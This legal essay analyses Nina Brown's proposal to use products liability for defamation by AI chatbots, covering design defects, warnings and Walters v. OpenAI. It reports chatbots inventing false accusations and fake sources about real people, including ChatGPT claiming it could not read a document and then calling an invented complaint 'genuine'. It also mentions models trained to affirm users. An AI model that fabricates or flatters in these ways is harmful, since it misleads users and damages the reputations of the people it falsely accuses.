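# Nina Brown's products-liability proposal for defamation by AI chatbots

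## What does Brown propose, and why treat a chatbot as a product?

In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, proposed that US courts use products liability to decide who is legally responsible when an AI chatbot makes a false and damaging statement about a real person. Products liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products, such as a soda bottle that explodes or a drug whose label omits a known danger. People whose reputations suffer from a falsehood have traditionally sued for defamation instead. The article appeared in a *Journal of Free Speech Law* symposium on artificial intelligence and speech, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

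A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to compose answers word by word. It sometimes produces a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, and some hallucinations concern real people. In April 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported two early cases. ChatGPT had generated claims that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was guilty in a foreign bribery scandal and that Jonathan Turley, a law professor in Washington, had been accused of sexual harassment over a class trip to Alaska. Turley had never taken such a trip, and the newspaper article that ChatGPT cited did not exist.

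No OpenAI employee wrote either statement. Brown describes a curtain with nobody behind it pulling levers, because the human "had taught the chatbot how to pull the levers on its own." She asks who, if anyone, is then legally responsible.

### The gap in defamation law

A defamation plaintiff in the United States must show that the defendant communicated a statement of fact about her to at least one other person, that the statement was false, that it damages her reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. Fault, which means a blameworthy state of mind or carelessness, is a fairly recent requirement. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Law Proofing the Future* that the historical rule was strict liability, so a newspaper that printed a damaging falsehood had to pay however carefully it had checked the story. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), holding that states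 may not impose liability without fault on a publisher or broadcaster. A private person must now prove at least negligence. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant, spiteful or not, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

The problem Brown sees is that these standards presuppose a mind. "Even the most sophisticated chatbots lack mental states," she writes (quoted in Calvert 2025, *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*). They cannot be careless or reckless, and probably cannot know that anything is false. The people who built the chatbot do have mental states, but they have usually never seen the sentence at issue. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia libel suit that OpenAI won in 2025, the company argued that there was no evidence anyone on its staff knew of the output before the user who prompted it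 read it.

The gap may not be very wide for private plaintiffs. Dickinson thinks existing defamation law needs no repair, because it has never required the defendant to write the offending words. Careless design or operation of a machine can be fault, just as a reporter's mistake can. He cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone company faced libel liability because its directory misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear." Tenzer, in *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise writes that AI "does little to disrupt" proof of the tort.

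Public figures are worse off. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, conclude that the state-of-mind requirement may in effect exempt AI companies from defamation liability, at least where the victim is a public figure. But Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, told The Washington Times that a developer shows actual malice if it is on notice of a particular falsehood, as OpenAI was after Hood's lawyers wrote to it, and lets the software keep repeating it. This exception doesn't help people who first learn of a statement after it has harmed them.

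So Brown's account of the gap is most persuasive for actual malice. When a private plaintiff accuses a developer of negligence, the problem is deciding what counts as careless. A jury can measure a journalist's story against the profession's habits of checking, but defamation law has no similar customs for assembling training data or testing a model before release. Products liability, however, has been judging engineers' decisions for decades.

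### What products liability offers

Modern products liability law owes much to Justice Roger Traynor of California, who argued in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries from their goods. According to Open Casebook's summary, he reasoned that a manufacturer can spread the loss across its customers while a badly injured person cannot, and that consumers are in a poor position to protect themselves. Brown also favours applying this law to chatbots because it already gives courts ways to assess the fault of designers and manufacturers, and she thinks its theories of liability are broad enough to adapt easily to new technology.

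Catherine Sharkey, a torts scholar at New York University, took a similar view. She told The Washington Times in the same April 2023 article that the law was not ready to attribute malice or intent to a machine, and that the future lay in product liability claims over faulty or negligent designs.

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable however good its quality control was, which is strict liability in the full sense. This category is of little help to someone defamed by a chatbot, because a model that hallucinates is ordinarily running as its developer built it, and other users get the same model.

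A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, and therefore in every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. A failure to warn is a defect in which warnings about a foreseeable risk are missing or inadequate. Lawyers still often plead design and warning claims as strict liability, but these claims are less strict than that label suggests. Deciding whether a ladder's design is unreasonably dangerous requires asking what a safer ladder would look like, what it would cost and whether it would still be useful as a ladder. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, accordingly treats a design as defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts usually decide this by weighing risk against utility. The Restatement's standard for warnings also depends on what was reasonable. Juries consider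 similar questions in negligence cases, and the Restatement's commentary says that the design standard serves the same general objectives as negligence.

Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that the central question in a products case is still whether the product is defective, not whether the company behaved unreasonably in making and selling it. Someone suing over a hallucination can therefore rely on evidence about the system, where an ordinary libel case would require evidence about somebody's beliefs.

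### Two ways to use it

Brown presents products liability "either as an alternative theory of liability or as a framework for assessing fault" within defamation. A plaintiff would have to prove quite different things under each.

If the products claim replaces the defamation claim, the plaintiff must show that the developer commercially distributes a product, that the product's design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused her a kind of harm that products liability compensates. For design defects, Brown's test is whether the developer built the model in a way that made it "likely to generate defamatory statements," as quoted in Margot Kaminski's 2024 Jotwell review, *Risky Speech Systems*. The plaintiff does not have to show what anyone at the company knew about the statement. She can sue even if she never used the chatbot, because products liability also protects bystanders,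 such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes.

The approach appeals to public figures because it could let them avoid having to prove actual malice. Kaminski describes it as "a sort of hack" to get around that requirement, and she doubts that Brown has done enough to show that the Supreme Court would permit it.

If products liability serves only as a measure of fault, the claim is still one for defamation. The plaintiff must prove a false statement of fact about her, communication to someone else and damage to her reputation. She uses the test for a defective design to show that the developer was negligent. A clinic at New York University's law school urged this approach on the court in *Walters*. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (2024), Musser, Wang and Karr cite Brown's article and argue that a plaintiff may be able to show negligence by pointing to a reasonable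 alternative design that the developer passed over. For public figures, they also argue that particularly egregious conduct in building or supervising a model could support an inference of actual malice.

In their version, the plaintiff has to identify a specific decision that the developer could reasonably have made differently. Many computer scientists think that developers can reduce hallucination but never eliminate it. If knowing about the general risk were enough for negligence, releasing any language model would be negligent, and Musser and colleagues ask the court to reject that theory.

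Volokh also uses a product case to support his account of negligence by AI companies. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law blog he founded, he cites *Gonzalez v. Autoliv*, a 2007 California decision on design defects. The court held that if a manufacturer never considered one type of injury its product might cause, that can be evidence of a defective design.

### Is a chatbot a product?

A standalone products-liability claim fails if the chatbot is not a product, and Brown concludes that it is one. Kaminski, who reports this conclusion, says readers may find the article's discussion of such hurdles "more or less convincing," and the case law supports both reactions.

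The first of two objections is that products are traditionally tangible goods, whereas a chatbot is software that people use through a website, which looks more like a service. If it is a service, the injured person must sue for ordinary negligence and show that the developer owed her a duty of care. Bexis (2023), a blogger on drug and device litigation, surveyed how American states treat electronic data and found that strict liability claims against internet companies had mostly failed, while negligence claims had done somewhat better. Many of those plaintiffs were also trying to get around Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. Brown's proposal need not face that problem, because a chatbot's invention about a mayor is not obviously anyone else's post.

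The other objection is more fundamental because it concerns the product's content rather than its form. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold the publisher liable. The judges reasoned that a book is a product as a physical object, but that the ideas and expression in it are not. They wrote, "We place a high priority on the unfettered exchange of ideas" (quoted in the Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI*), and feared that liability would deter authors from writing about subjects such as cutting trees or keeping bees.

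*Winter* is less hostile to Brown's proposal than it first appears, although a false accusation from ChatGPT resembles the mushroom guide in that incorrect words harmed someone. The judges accepted earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. They remarked in passing that software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed might belong in the same category. Developers sell chatbots as tools for getting answers. The judges' worry that liability would frighten authors also has less force when the words are defamatory, since authors have always faced liability for defamation and the mushroom guide defamed nobody.

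The most important ruling on chatbots themselves is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after months of conversation with characters on the Character A.I. app. The company moved to dismiss her products claims, arguing that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On 21 May 2025 the judge let the claims proceed, but she treated the app as a product only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks July 2026 Update* (2026).

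That reservation is awkward for defamation claims. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. One can describe most of these flaws without quoting the characters. But a person whom a chatbot has called a criminal is complaining about the words themselves. A judge who took the reservation literally could rule that her injury comes from an expression within the app and that she must sue under defamation law instead.

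Brown has a partial reply in the kinds of defect she has in mind. Kaminski lists datasets full of false content, a preference for the sensational over the accurate, no steps to make hallucination less likely, and no testing. The developer makes all of these choices before anyone types a question. It also helps Brown that the judge in Garcia counted users' inability to exclude indecent content among the design allegations, because nobody can describe that flaw without referring to what the chatbot produces. A missing check on accusations against named people seems similar. The argument is reasonable, but no court has accepted it in a case about reputation.

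*Garcia* will not produce an answer from a higher court either, because the trial judge refused permission for an early appeal and the parties settled in January 2026. Other courts will consider the question, including in a consolidated California action against OpenAI that, according to National Law Review, pleads strict liability, negligence and failure to warn over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health and safety. But product status remains in dispute even where plaintiffs win. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user, but according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court in that case had been unwilling to extend product liability doctrine to social media.

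### Does lost reputation count?

Even if a chatbot is a product, a defamed person has usually suffered no physical injury, and the economic loss rule bars many tort claims for financial loss without injury to a person or to property other than the product. For example, if a conveyor belt breaks and a factory loses a week's orders, the owner cannot sue in tort for the lost profits and must rely on the contract with the seller.

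Kaminski reports that Brown thinks the rule is no obstacle. General tort law offers at least two arguments for this view. First, the rule exists largely to hold buyers and sellers to their contract, and the victim of a hallucination has no contract with the developer. Second, loss of reputation is more than a financial loss, and libel law protects against it even when nobody can put a figure on the damage. Volokh points out that in most states a libel plaintiff need not prove any particular financial loss, although the First Amendment limits this.

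These arguments show that the economic loss rule may not apply to damage to reputation, but they do not show that products liability covers it. The Restatement refers to harm to persons or property, and courts have generally taken harm to a person to mean bodily harm. Lawfare describes the typical case as physical injury or property damage. A judge could agree with Brown about the economic loss rule and still dismiss the claim, because reputational harm is not the kind of injury that products liability covers.

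Volokh (2023), in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits*, sets out an argument that the law might limit liability for negligent design to harm to people and property, and exclude harm to reputation, because death and physical injury are more serious harms to society. He doesn't quite adopt the argument. He calls the question hard, and notes as a counterargument that other businesses generally have to pay for the damage they do.

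The law firm Benesch advises people suing over AI falsehoods to document concrete losses such as lost business, withdrawn invitations and damaged relationships. That advice is sensible in a defamation case but can weaken a products claim. The more a plaintiff's evidence consists of lost business, the more her claim resembles the purely financial loss that the economic loss rule excludes. Brown's threshold argument about reputational harm is weaker than her argument that a chatbot is a product, because *Garcia* is at least a partial precedent for the product argument and there is no comparable ruling for reputational harm.

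A plaintiff who uses products liability only to measure fault in a defamation claim avoids both threshold problems. Defamation law already compensates for lost reputation, and a judge can ask whether a developer passed over a reasonable alternative design without deciding that a chatbot is a product. But the plaintiff must still satisfy every other requirement of defamation law, including actual malice if she is a public figure.

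Legislation could change the position of a plaintiff who brings only a products claim. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would class AI systems as products under federal law, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan offered a new proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive already treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market from December 2026. However, it compensates only for death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, so it does not cover harm to reputation.

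## When would a chatbot's design be defective?

Under Brown's standard, a chatbot may have a design defect if the developer built it in a way that made it likely to generate defamatory statements. The word "likely" is hard to interpret. If a chatbot invents an accusation against a real person once in every million answers, it will defame somebody in very few conversations, but at a billion answers a day it will produce a thousand false accusations daily. If that is enough to meet the standard, every language model is defective. The standard makes more sense if "likely" means more likely than necessary. The four examples from Brown that Kaminski lists in a review for Jotwell fit this reading, because each describes something that a developer could have done differently.

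### Brown's four examples

Brown's first example of a defective design is a dataset full of false content. A plaintiff would have to show that the developer used sources it should have known were unreliable, that it could have filtered them out, and that these sources made the statement about her more likely. The developer holds most of the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may soon require developers to produce logs showing where their training data came from.

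Even with the logs, causation is hard to prove. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley write in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that hallucination "isn't a problem of bad inputs", because a model that predicts plausible words can produce an accusation that appears nowhere in its training data. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false claim that Lemley was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They attribute this to his academic articles about trade secrets, so cleaner data would not have protected him. No one can check the data line by line either, because a model the size of GPT-3, released in 2020, calls for roughly 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

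A plaintiff can more realistically object to a whole source of training data. In 2022 a computer scientist trained a model on 4chan, an internet forum notorious for incendiary content, and used it to generate 15,000 posts there. Musser and colleagues argue that a developer who did this knowing the forum was full of damaging falsehoods about particular public figures might even have shown actual malice towards them.

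Brown's second example is a design that prioritizes sensational content over accuracy. Whether a model does this depends on what its developer rewards. After the initial training, developers refine a model with sample answers, often written by paid contractors, and with people's ratings of its output. A plaintiff would want the instructions given to those contractors and raters, and any internal test that showed a livelier version of the model was less accurate before the company released it anyway.

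A plaintiff is unlikely to find a memo in which the developer asked for scandalous output. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a related allegation in recent lawsuits, that developers train some models to keep a conversation going by affirming what users say. Such a model could defame a named teacher if a user asks why he lost his job when he never did. It may be easier to prove that a developer designed its model to answer even when it lacks the information. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, points out that grading correct answers without penalising wrong ones gives developers a reason to train models to attempt every question. The developer's scoring rules would show whether it did so.

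The third example, a failure to take steps against hallucination, describes almost no major developer if read literally. Musser and colleagues mention Anthropic's use of human feedback in 2022 to improve its model's answers, and OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which works through a problem and checks its reasoning for flaws before replying. A plaintiff will therefore have to name a specific step the developer did not take, and will probably need an expert to explain what that step would have achieved.

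The last example, a failure to test, doesn't harm anyone by itself. The plaintiff has to show what a test would have revealed and how a reasonable developer would have responded. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh examined OpenAI's 100-page technical report on GPT-4. The report described the company's attempts to provoke harmful output, including advice on self-harm and plans for attacks, but he found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation. Under *Autoliv*, that omission would count against the company but wouldn't settle the question. A developer would find it harder to explain such an omission now than in early 2023, before the complaints by Hood and Walters.

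### Weighing risk against utility

Under the risk-utility test, a court would assess these complaints by comparing the chatbot the developer built with a safer version it could have built. In Georgia, where Walters sued, the state's highest court has called the reasonable alternative design the "heart" of a design-defect case. Musser and colleagues also cite that court's 1994 decision in *Banks v. ICI Americas*, under which the alternative must have been safer, technologically feasible and "a marketable reality" when the maker designed the product.

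Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot's false accusations cause $5 million of harm a year, and that a source check would prevent $3.5 million of it. The check looks for a published source before the chatbot presents an accusation as fact. A design without the check is defective if the check costs less than the harm it prevents. That would be true if it cost $2.5 million a year in computing and lost useful answers. If it cost $5 million, the developer could leave it out.

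A check costing $4 million would also fail the test, even though the chatbot does $5 million of harm, because the check would prevent only $3.5 million of it. Once the developer has installed a worthwhile check, the people who suffer the remaining $1.5 million of harm have no design claim unless they can identify a further improvement that justifies its cost. Under the risk-utility test, a useful chatbot can therefore make some false accusations without being defective in design.

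Real evidence will be much less tidy. A developer knows what it spends on computing, but there is no market price for the useful answers that a cautious chatbot withholds, such as a true account of a politician's bribery conviction. Juries put a figure on lost reputation for one plaintiff at a time, but the test requires an estimate for everyone the design might harm. Courts therefore weigh risk against utility without requiring a numerical calculation.

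Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it performed less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test does not require an alternative design or an estimate of costs. According to Mondaq, people suing AI companies now argue both that chatbots are less safe than consumers expect and that the risks of their design outweigh the benefits.

The test seems attractive to people defamed by a chatbot, because jurors don't need a computer scientist to see that an answer about a mayor should not include an invented prison sentence. But many chatbot users have learned to expect mistakes. The test also centres on the consumer, and the defamed person may never have used the chatbot. California courts restrict the test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, which would probably exclude a dispute about how to train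 a language model. Most defamation plaintiffs will therefore probably need to propose a specific alternative design.

### Safer designs that a plaintiff could propose

Volokh wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy that he had expected ChatGPT's creators to check its quotations. In his tests, ChatGPT had produced apparently spurious quotations attributed to Reuters and The Washington Post, which made false accusations look like reported news. He proposed that software look for the quoted words in the training data before showing them to the user. A version that also looked up cited articles could have caught the false story about Turley. Matching text is a familiar computing task, so this is probably one of the cheaper safeguards, but it would not catch accusations made without a quotation or citation.

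If checking quotations proved infeasible, Volokh would have chatbots stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals. He thought users would lose little, because in many of his tests most of the quotations were wrong. Those tests date from 2023, and a developer whose chatbot now quotes accurately could reply that the change would remove something valuable.

Retrieval would cover more statements. The software searches for relevant documents, composes an answer from them, and links to them so that the user can check the answer. This requires more computing and slows the response, and it fails when a document is wrong or is about someone else. In *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, Wang and Musser mention a search engine that used GPT-4 to summarise its results and confused a professor with a convicted terrorist who had a similar name.

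The strictest form of retrieval would only quote its sources. Google already uses something like this for several features, according to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, but such a system cannot generate new content, so it couldn't draft a letter or explain a court ruling in plain English. A court might well consider it a different product from a chatbot, and design-defect law does not require a maker to sell a different product.

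Developers can also train a model to decline when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's own models on a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model therefore gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. The questions were not specifically about accusations, but the comparison would give a plaintiff a strong example of a large gain in safety with a small loss of useful answers.

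Declining would particularly help people who are not famous. Henderson and his co-authors explain that when a name appears rarely in the training data, a model may fall back on a statistical best guess. This design fails when a model assigns high confidence to a false answer, because nothing then triggers the refusal. Refusals also have to last through the conversation. In the conversation that led to *Walters*, ChatGPT first replied that it could not read the legal document. It then reversed itself and later described a complaint it had invented as "genuine".

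A narrower design would recheck only accusations against named people. Volokh asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. Its answer listed two, and described the first as accused of plagiarism but not convicted. When Volokh asked for more detail, the next answer retracted the allegations. He suggests that the software could run such a follow-up query automatically whenever it detects an allegation of misconduct, before the user sees anything. Since most answers accuse nobody, the added computing should be modest. But the second query may repeat the mistake or remove a true accusation, and software that looks for words such as "convicted" will miss insinuations.

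All these safeguards operate before anyone complains, whereas Volokh's "notice-and-blocking" begins with a complaint. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he imagines a man called R.R. telling a developer that its chatbot has invented quotations about him and a federal prosecution. An employee could confirm the mistake with a few searches and add the allegation to a table of assertions the chatbot must not output. A filter would check each answer against the table, so the developer would not have to retrain the model.

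Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some reworded versions of the accusation. Musser and colleagues cite a December 2024 press report that certain names made ChatGPT "grind to a halt", apparently because OpenAI had placed filters on them. Filtering a name outright also prevents the chatbot from discussing other people with that name. Someone must also read the complaints, and Volokh would not expect the developer to investigate an allegation that a credible source made and its subject disputes. But he argues that the developer should have to prove that blocking is impracticable, given how much else these companies already filter.

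Volokh offers notice-and-blocking as a way to prove actual malice, but its absence can also support a design-defect claim. A developer that releases a chatbot with no way to receive complaints or block a particular falsehood has made a design choice, and a plaintiff can compare the cost of a complaints system with the repeated harm it would prevent.

### Does a rival's lower hallucination rate prove the point?

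A plaintiff might try to avoid arguing over individual safeguards by pointing to a competitor whose model hallucinates less. AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, appears to offer this comparison. The lowest listed hallucination rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. When the test launched in November 2025, the firm found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

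*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines the hallucination rate as the proportion of incorrect guesses when the model does not know the answer. The calculation excludes correct answers, so a rate of 4% does not mean that 4% of a model's answers are false. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Another model answers 30 correctly, guesses wrongly on 14 and declines 56, for a rate of 14 out of 70, or 20%. The second model's rate is a third of the first's, although it gives 14 false answers and the first gives 12.

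The rate is an even less direct measure of how often a chatbot defames people. The test covers factual knowledge in several fields, and most wrong answers about science or software don't damage anyone's reputation. It also measures what a model can recall, while a person asking about a local mayor may use a chatbot that searches the web first. A model could do well on the test and still confuse people who share a name.

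Still, the figures are useful evidence that a leading developer can build a model that seldom guesses, which makes it hard for a competitor to argue that frequent guessing is unavoidable. The Restatement treats competitors' designs as relevant to whether an alternative was practicable. But the plaintiff must still identify what Google did differently, since a low score doesn't reveal the method, and show that the developer she is suing could have done the same without losing too many correct answers. She must also compare models from the right period, because a recent result is weak evidence of what was feasible for a chatbot designed in 2023. OpenAI's comparison of its own two models is better evidence of feasibility than a rival's score, because OpenAI plainly had the necessary technology once it had built the second model.

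### Design defects as evidence of negligence

Musser and colleagues apply the same reasoning within a defamation claim, but only to decisions a developer makes before releasing a model. For the period after release, they compare the developer to an employer supervising an employee in their *Walters* brief, and ask whether the developer failed to use available filters or other controls.

They find a precedent for this in defamation law. Courts judging a publisher's negligence already consider whether it followed the profession's customs for investigating a story. Under the brief's proposal, they would also consider the industry's customs for building a model. Custom cannot be the whole standard, though, because developers could then protect themselves by all omitting the same precaution. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working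 radios, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Dickinson quotes the passage in his history of safety rules for elevators.

Another question in the brief is whether Walters had identified a design decision that would have prevented the statements about him. This requires more than showing that the chatbot was defective. The source check in the invented example prevents 70% of the harm, so if all the accusations are about equally damaging, it would more probably than not have stopped any given one. A cheap check that prevented 30% of the harm could still be worth installing, which would make a design without it defective, but most victims could not show on those figures that it would have helped them. They would need evidence about their own case, perhaps from putting the same question to the chatbot with the check switched on. Musser and colleagues doubted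 that OpenAI could have prevented the statements about Walters, and the court later found no negligence.

Dickinson reaches a similar position through ordinary defamation law, which he says makes a developer liable when a defective design caused the publication. If no better design was available, the developer is liable only if it learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it despite an opportunity to correct it. Because design claims have moved closer to negligence, as he notes, Brown's standalone products claim would differ less than one might expect from a private plaintiff's negligence claim for defamation. The same expert evidence about a safer design would be central to both.

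Some errors may not be traceable to a design flaw. Dickinson discusses a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle. The cause might be a coding choice, imperfect training data or an unforeseeable interaction between systems. He writes that courts could either leave the injured person without compensation or impose truly strict liability, as they do for manufacturing defects. Strict liability is much less available for defamation, because a developer would claim the protection that *Gertz* gives publishers against liability without fault. A person defamed by a chatbot will therefore probably lose if her experts cannot say what the developer should have built instead.

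## Are warnings and disclaimers enough?

A plaintiff who cannot propose a safer design might still argue that the developer should have warned people better. To win on failure to warn, she must show that the developer could foresee the risk, that a reasonable warning would have reduced it, and that the lack of one caused her harm. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes this kind of defect as involving hidden risks that a manufacturer cannot design away. Hallucination seems to fit, since developers probably cannot eliminate it. However, OpenAI has warned about it since releasing ChatGPT, when it announced that the system "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." A plaintiff would therefore have to argue that the warnings were inadequate.

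In the introduction posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, Brown writes that "some safeguards are in place" but doesn't discuss warnings. Kaminski's Jotwell review covers Brown's standard for defective design but doesn't mention failure to warn. General products law is the better guide here, though it wasn't written to address harm to reputation.

### The person who never saw the warning

A chatbot's disclaimer warns the user, but a defamatory answer harms the person it describes, who never saw the disclaimer and agreed to nothing. Warnings can protect bystanders who are able to act on them, as when a pedestrian hears a lorry's reversing alarm and steps aside. But showing the disclaimer to the person described wouldn't help, because they can't avoid a conversation they don't know is taking place.

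Some warnings, such as a lawnmower label that says to keep children away, protect other people by changing what the user does. A disclaimer can protect the mayor in the same way if the user reads it, doubts the accusation and checks it before acting on or repeating it.

Whether a user checks a chatbot's claim depends partly on how much a mistake would hurt him. A journalist who prints a false accusation may have to pay damages. An employer choosing between two similar applicants loses almost nothing by rejecting the one a chatbot has linked to a theft. Even if he understands the warning and thinks the story is probably false, he may still prefer the other applicant.

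Users who have something to lose don't always check either. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* mentions lawyers whom a court sanctioned after they relied on ChatGPT despite its warnings. One of its authors, after months with a paid account, had seen only one warning, a line in small type at the bottom of each chat. Users also have less reason to check an answer after receiving many correct ones. OpenAI predicted this problem in its documentation for GPT-4, which Musser and colleagues quote: "Hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful".

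Some warnings have also become rarer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Companies Should Be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* cites a study in which fewer than 1% of models' answers to medical questions in 2025 included a warning. Products law generally does not require warnings about risks that users already know, and a developer could argue that everyone now knows chatbots make mistakes. But users can't identify a particular wrong answer just from knowing that chatbots make mistakes.

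A more useful warning would appear next to the accusation and state that the software had found no source for it. To produce that warning, the software must detect accusations and search for sources, and a developer that has built those functions could withhold the accusation instead.

This is one reason products law does not generally let a warning replace a reasonable safer design. Under the Restatement's commentary, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. The Texas Supreme Court took this view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic had ignored a prominent label and fitted a tyre to a wheel of the wrong size, and the tyre exploded. The manufacturer still had to pay, because competitors had adopted a design that made such explosions less likely. An older Restatement, by contrast,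 treated a product as free of defects if it was safe for anyone who followed its warnings, and some courts have relied on it.

The newer rule suits defamation particularly well because the person accused, unlike the mechanic, had no label to read. If an inexpensive source check would have prevented the accusation, a disclaimer beneath the text box is a poor reason to excuse the developer. If no reasonable design would have prevented it, the warning matters more, but the plaintiff must then show that better wording or placement would have changed what this particular user did.

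### Can the user sign away someone else's claim?

So far the disclaimer has served as a product warning. A developer may also use it as a contractual waiver, as a sign that readers should not take the output as fact, or as evidence that the developer took care. The same disclaimer can work for one of these purposes and fail for another.

A disclaimer fails most clearly as a waiver. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh explains that users may perhaps waive their own right to sue over wrong information, but not the rights of the people the chatbot defames. OpenAI's 2024 terms made the user responsible for ChatGPT's output. Musser and colleagues object that users cannot negotiate these terms and that the people defamed are "not even at the table". Such a clause might help OpenAI recover money from a user, but it cannot bind Hood or Turley.

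### What happened in Walters v. OpenAI

The other two uses came before a Georgia trial court in *Walters*. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen its press release and had a copy of the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he began by pasting parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.

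Riehl then opened a new conversation and supplied a link instead. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary of a different case, in which an unnamed treasurer of the foundation had embezzled its money. When he tried once more, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and an old friend of Riehl's.

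Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement, but ChatGPT produced the text of a complaint against him, with a case number that belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. When Riehl asked about news coverage, it replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. Riehl called Alan Gottlieb, the head of the foundation, who confirmed that the story was invented. Riehl knew the accusation was false within about an hour and a half of receiving it, and he never published it. The next day, he and Walters entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the accusation.

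The terms Riehl accepted warned of output that "does not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts", and a similar warning stayed on the screen below the text box. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT could give answers he called "flat-out fictional".

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning it won without a trial. She gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he could not recover damages.

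### Would a reader take the answer as fact?

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. The judge relied on the repeated disclaimers, on ChatGPT's statements about its cutoff date and lack of internet access, and on Riehl's experience. She wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it", according to Goldman's technology law blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

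That reasoning merges the question of whether the output made a factual claim with the question of whether Riehl was sure the claim was true. A parody makes no factual claim, so nobody would telephone a source to check it. Riehl checked because the output did make a factual claim and he wanted to know whether it was true. Volokh had drawn this distinction two years earlier. He argued that if a newspaper calls John Smith a child molester, it cannot escape a libel suit by printing a front-page notice that it sometimes makes mistakes. Someone who passes on a rumour can also be liable, even if he calls it a rumour and adds that he doesn't believe it.

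Volokh accepts that a label such as "fiction" or "parody" may work, because it can tell readers that the text makes no factual claim. But AI companies advertise their chatbots as generally reliable and admit only to some errors. A Georgia precedent, *Harcrow v. Struhar* (1999), gives him some support. The defendant had written that he was not saying the plaintiffs were responsible for an atrocious act, but the court held that this did not cancel the plain meaning of his accusation.

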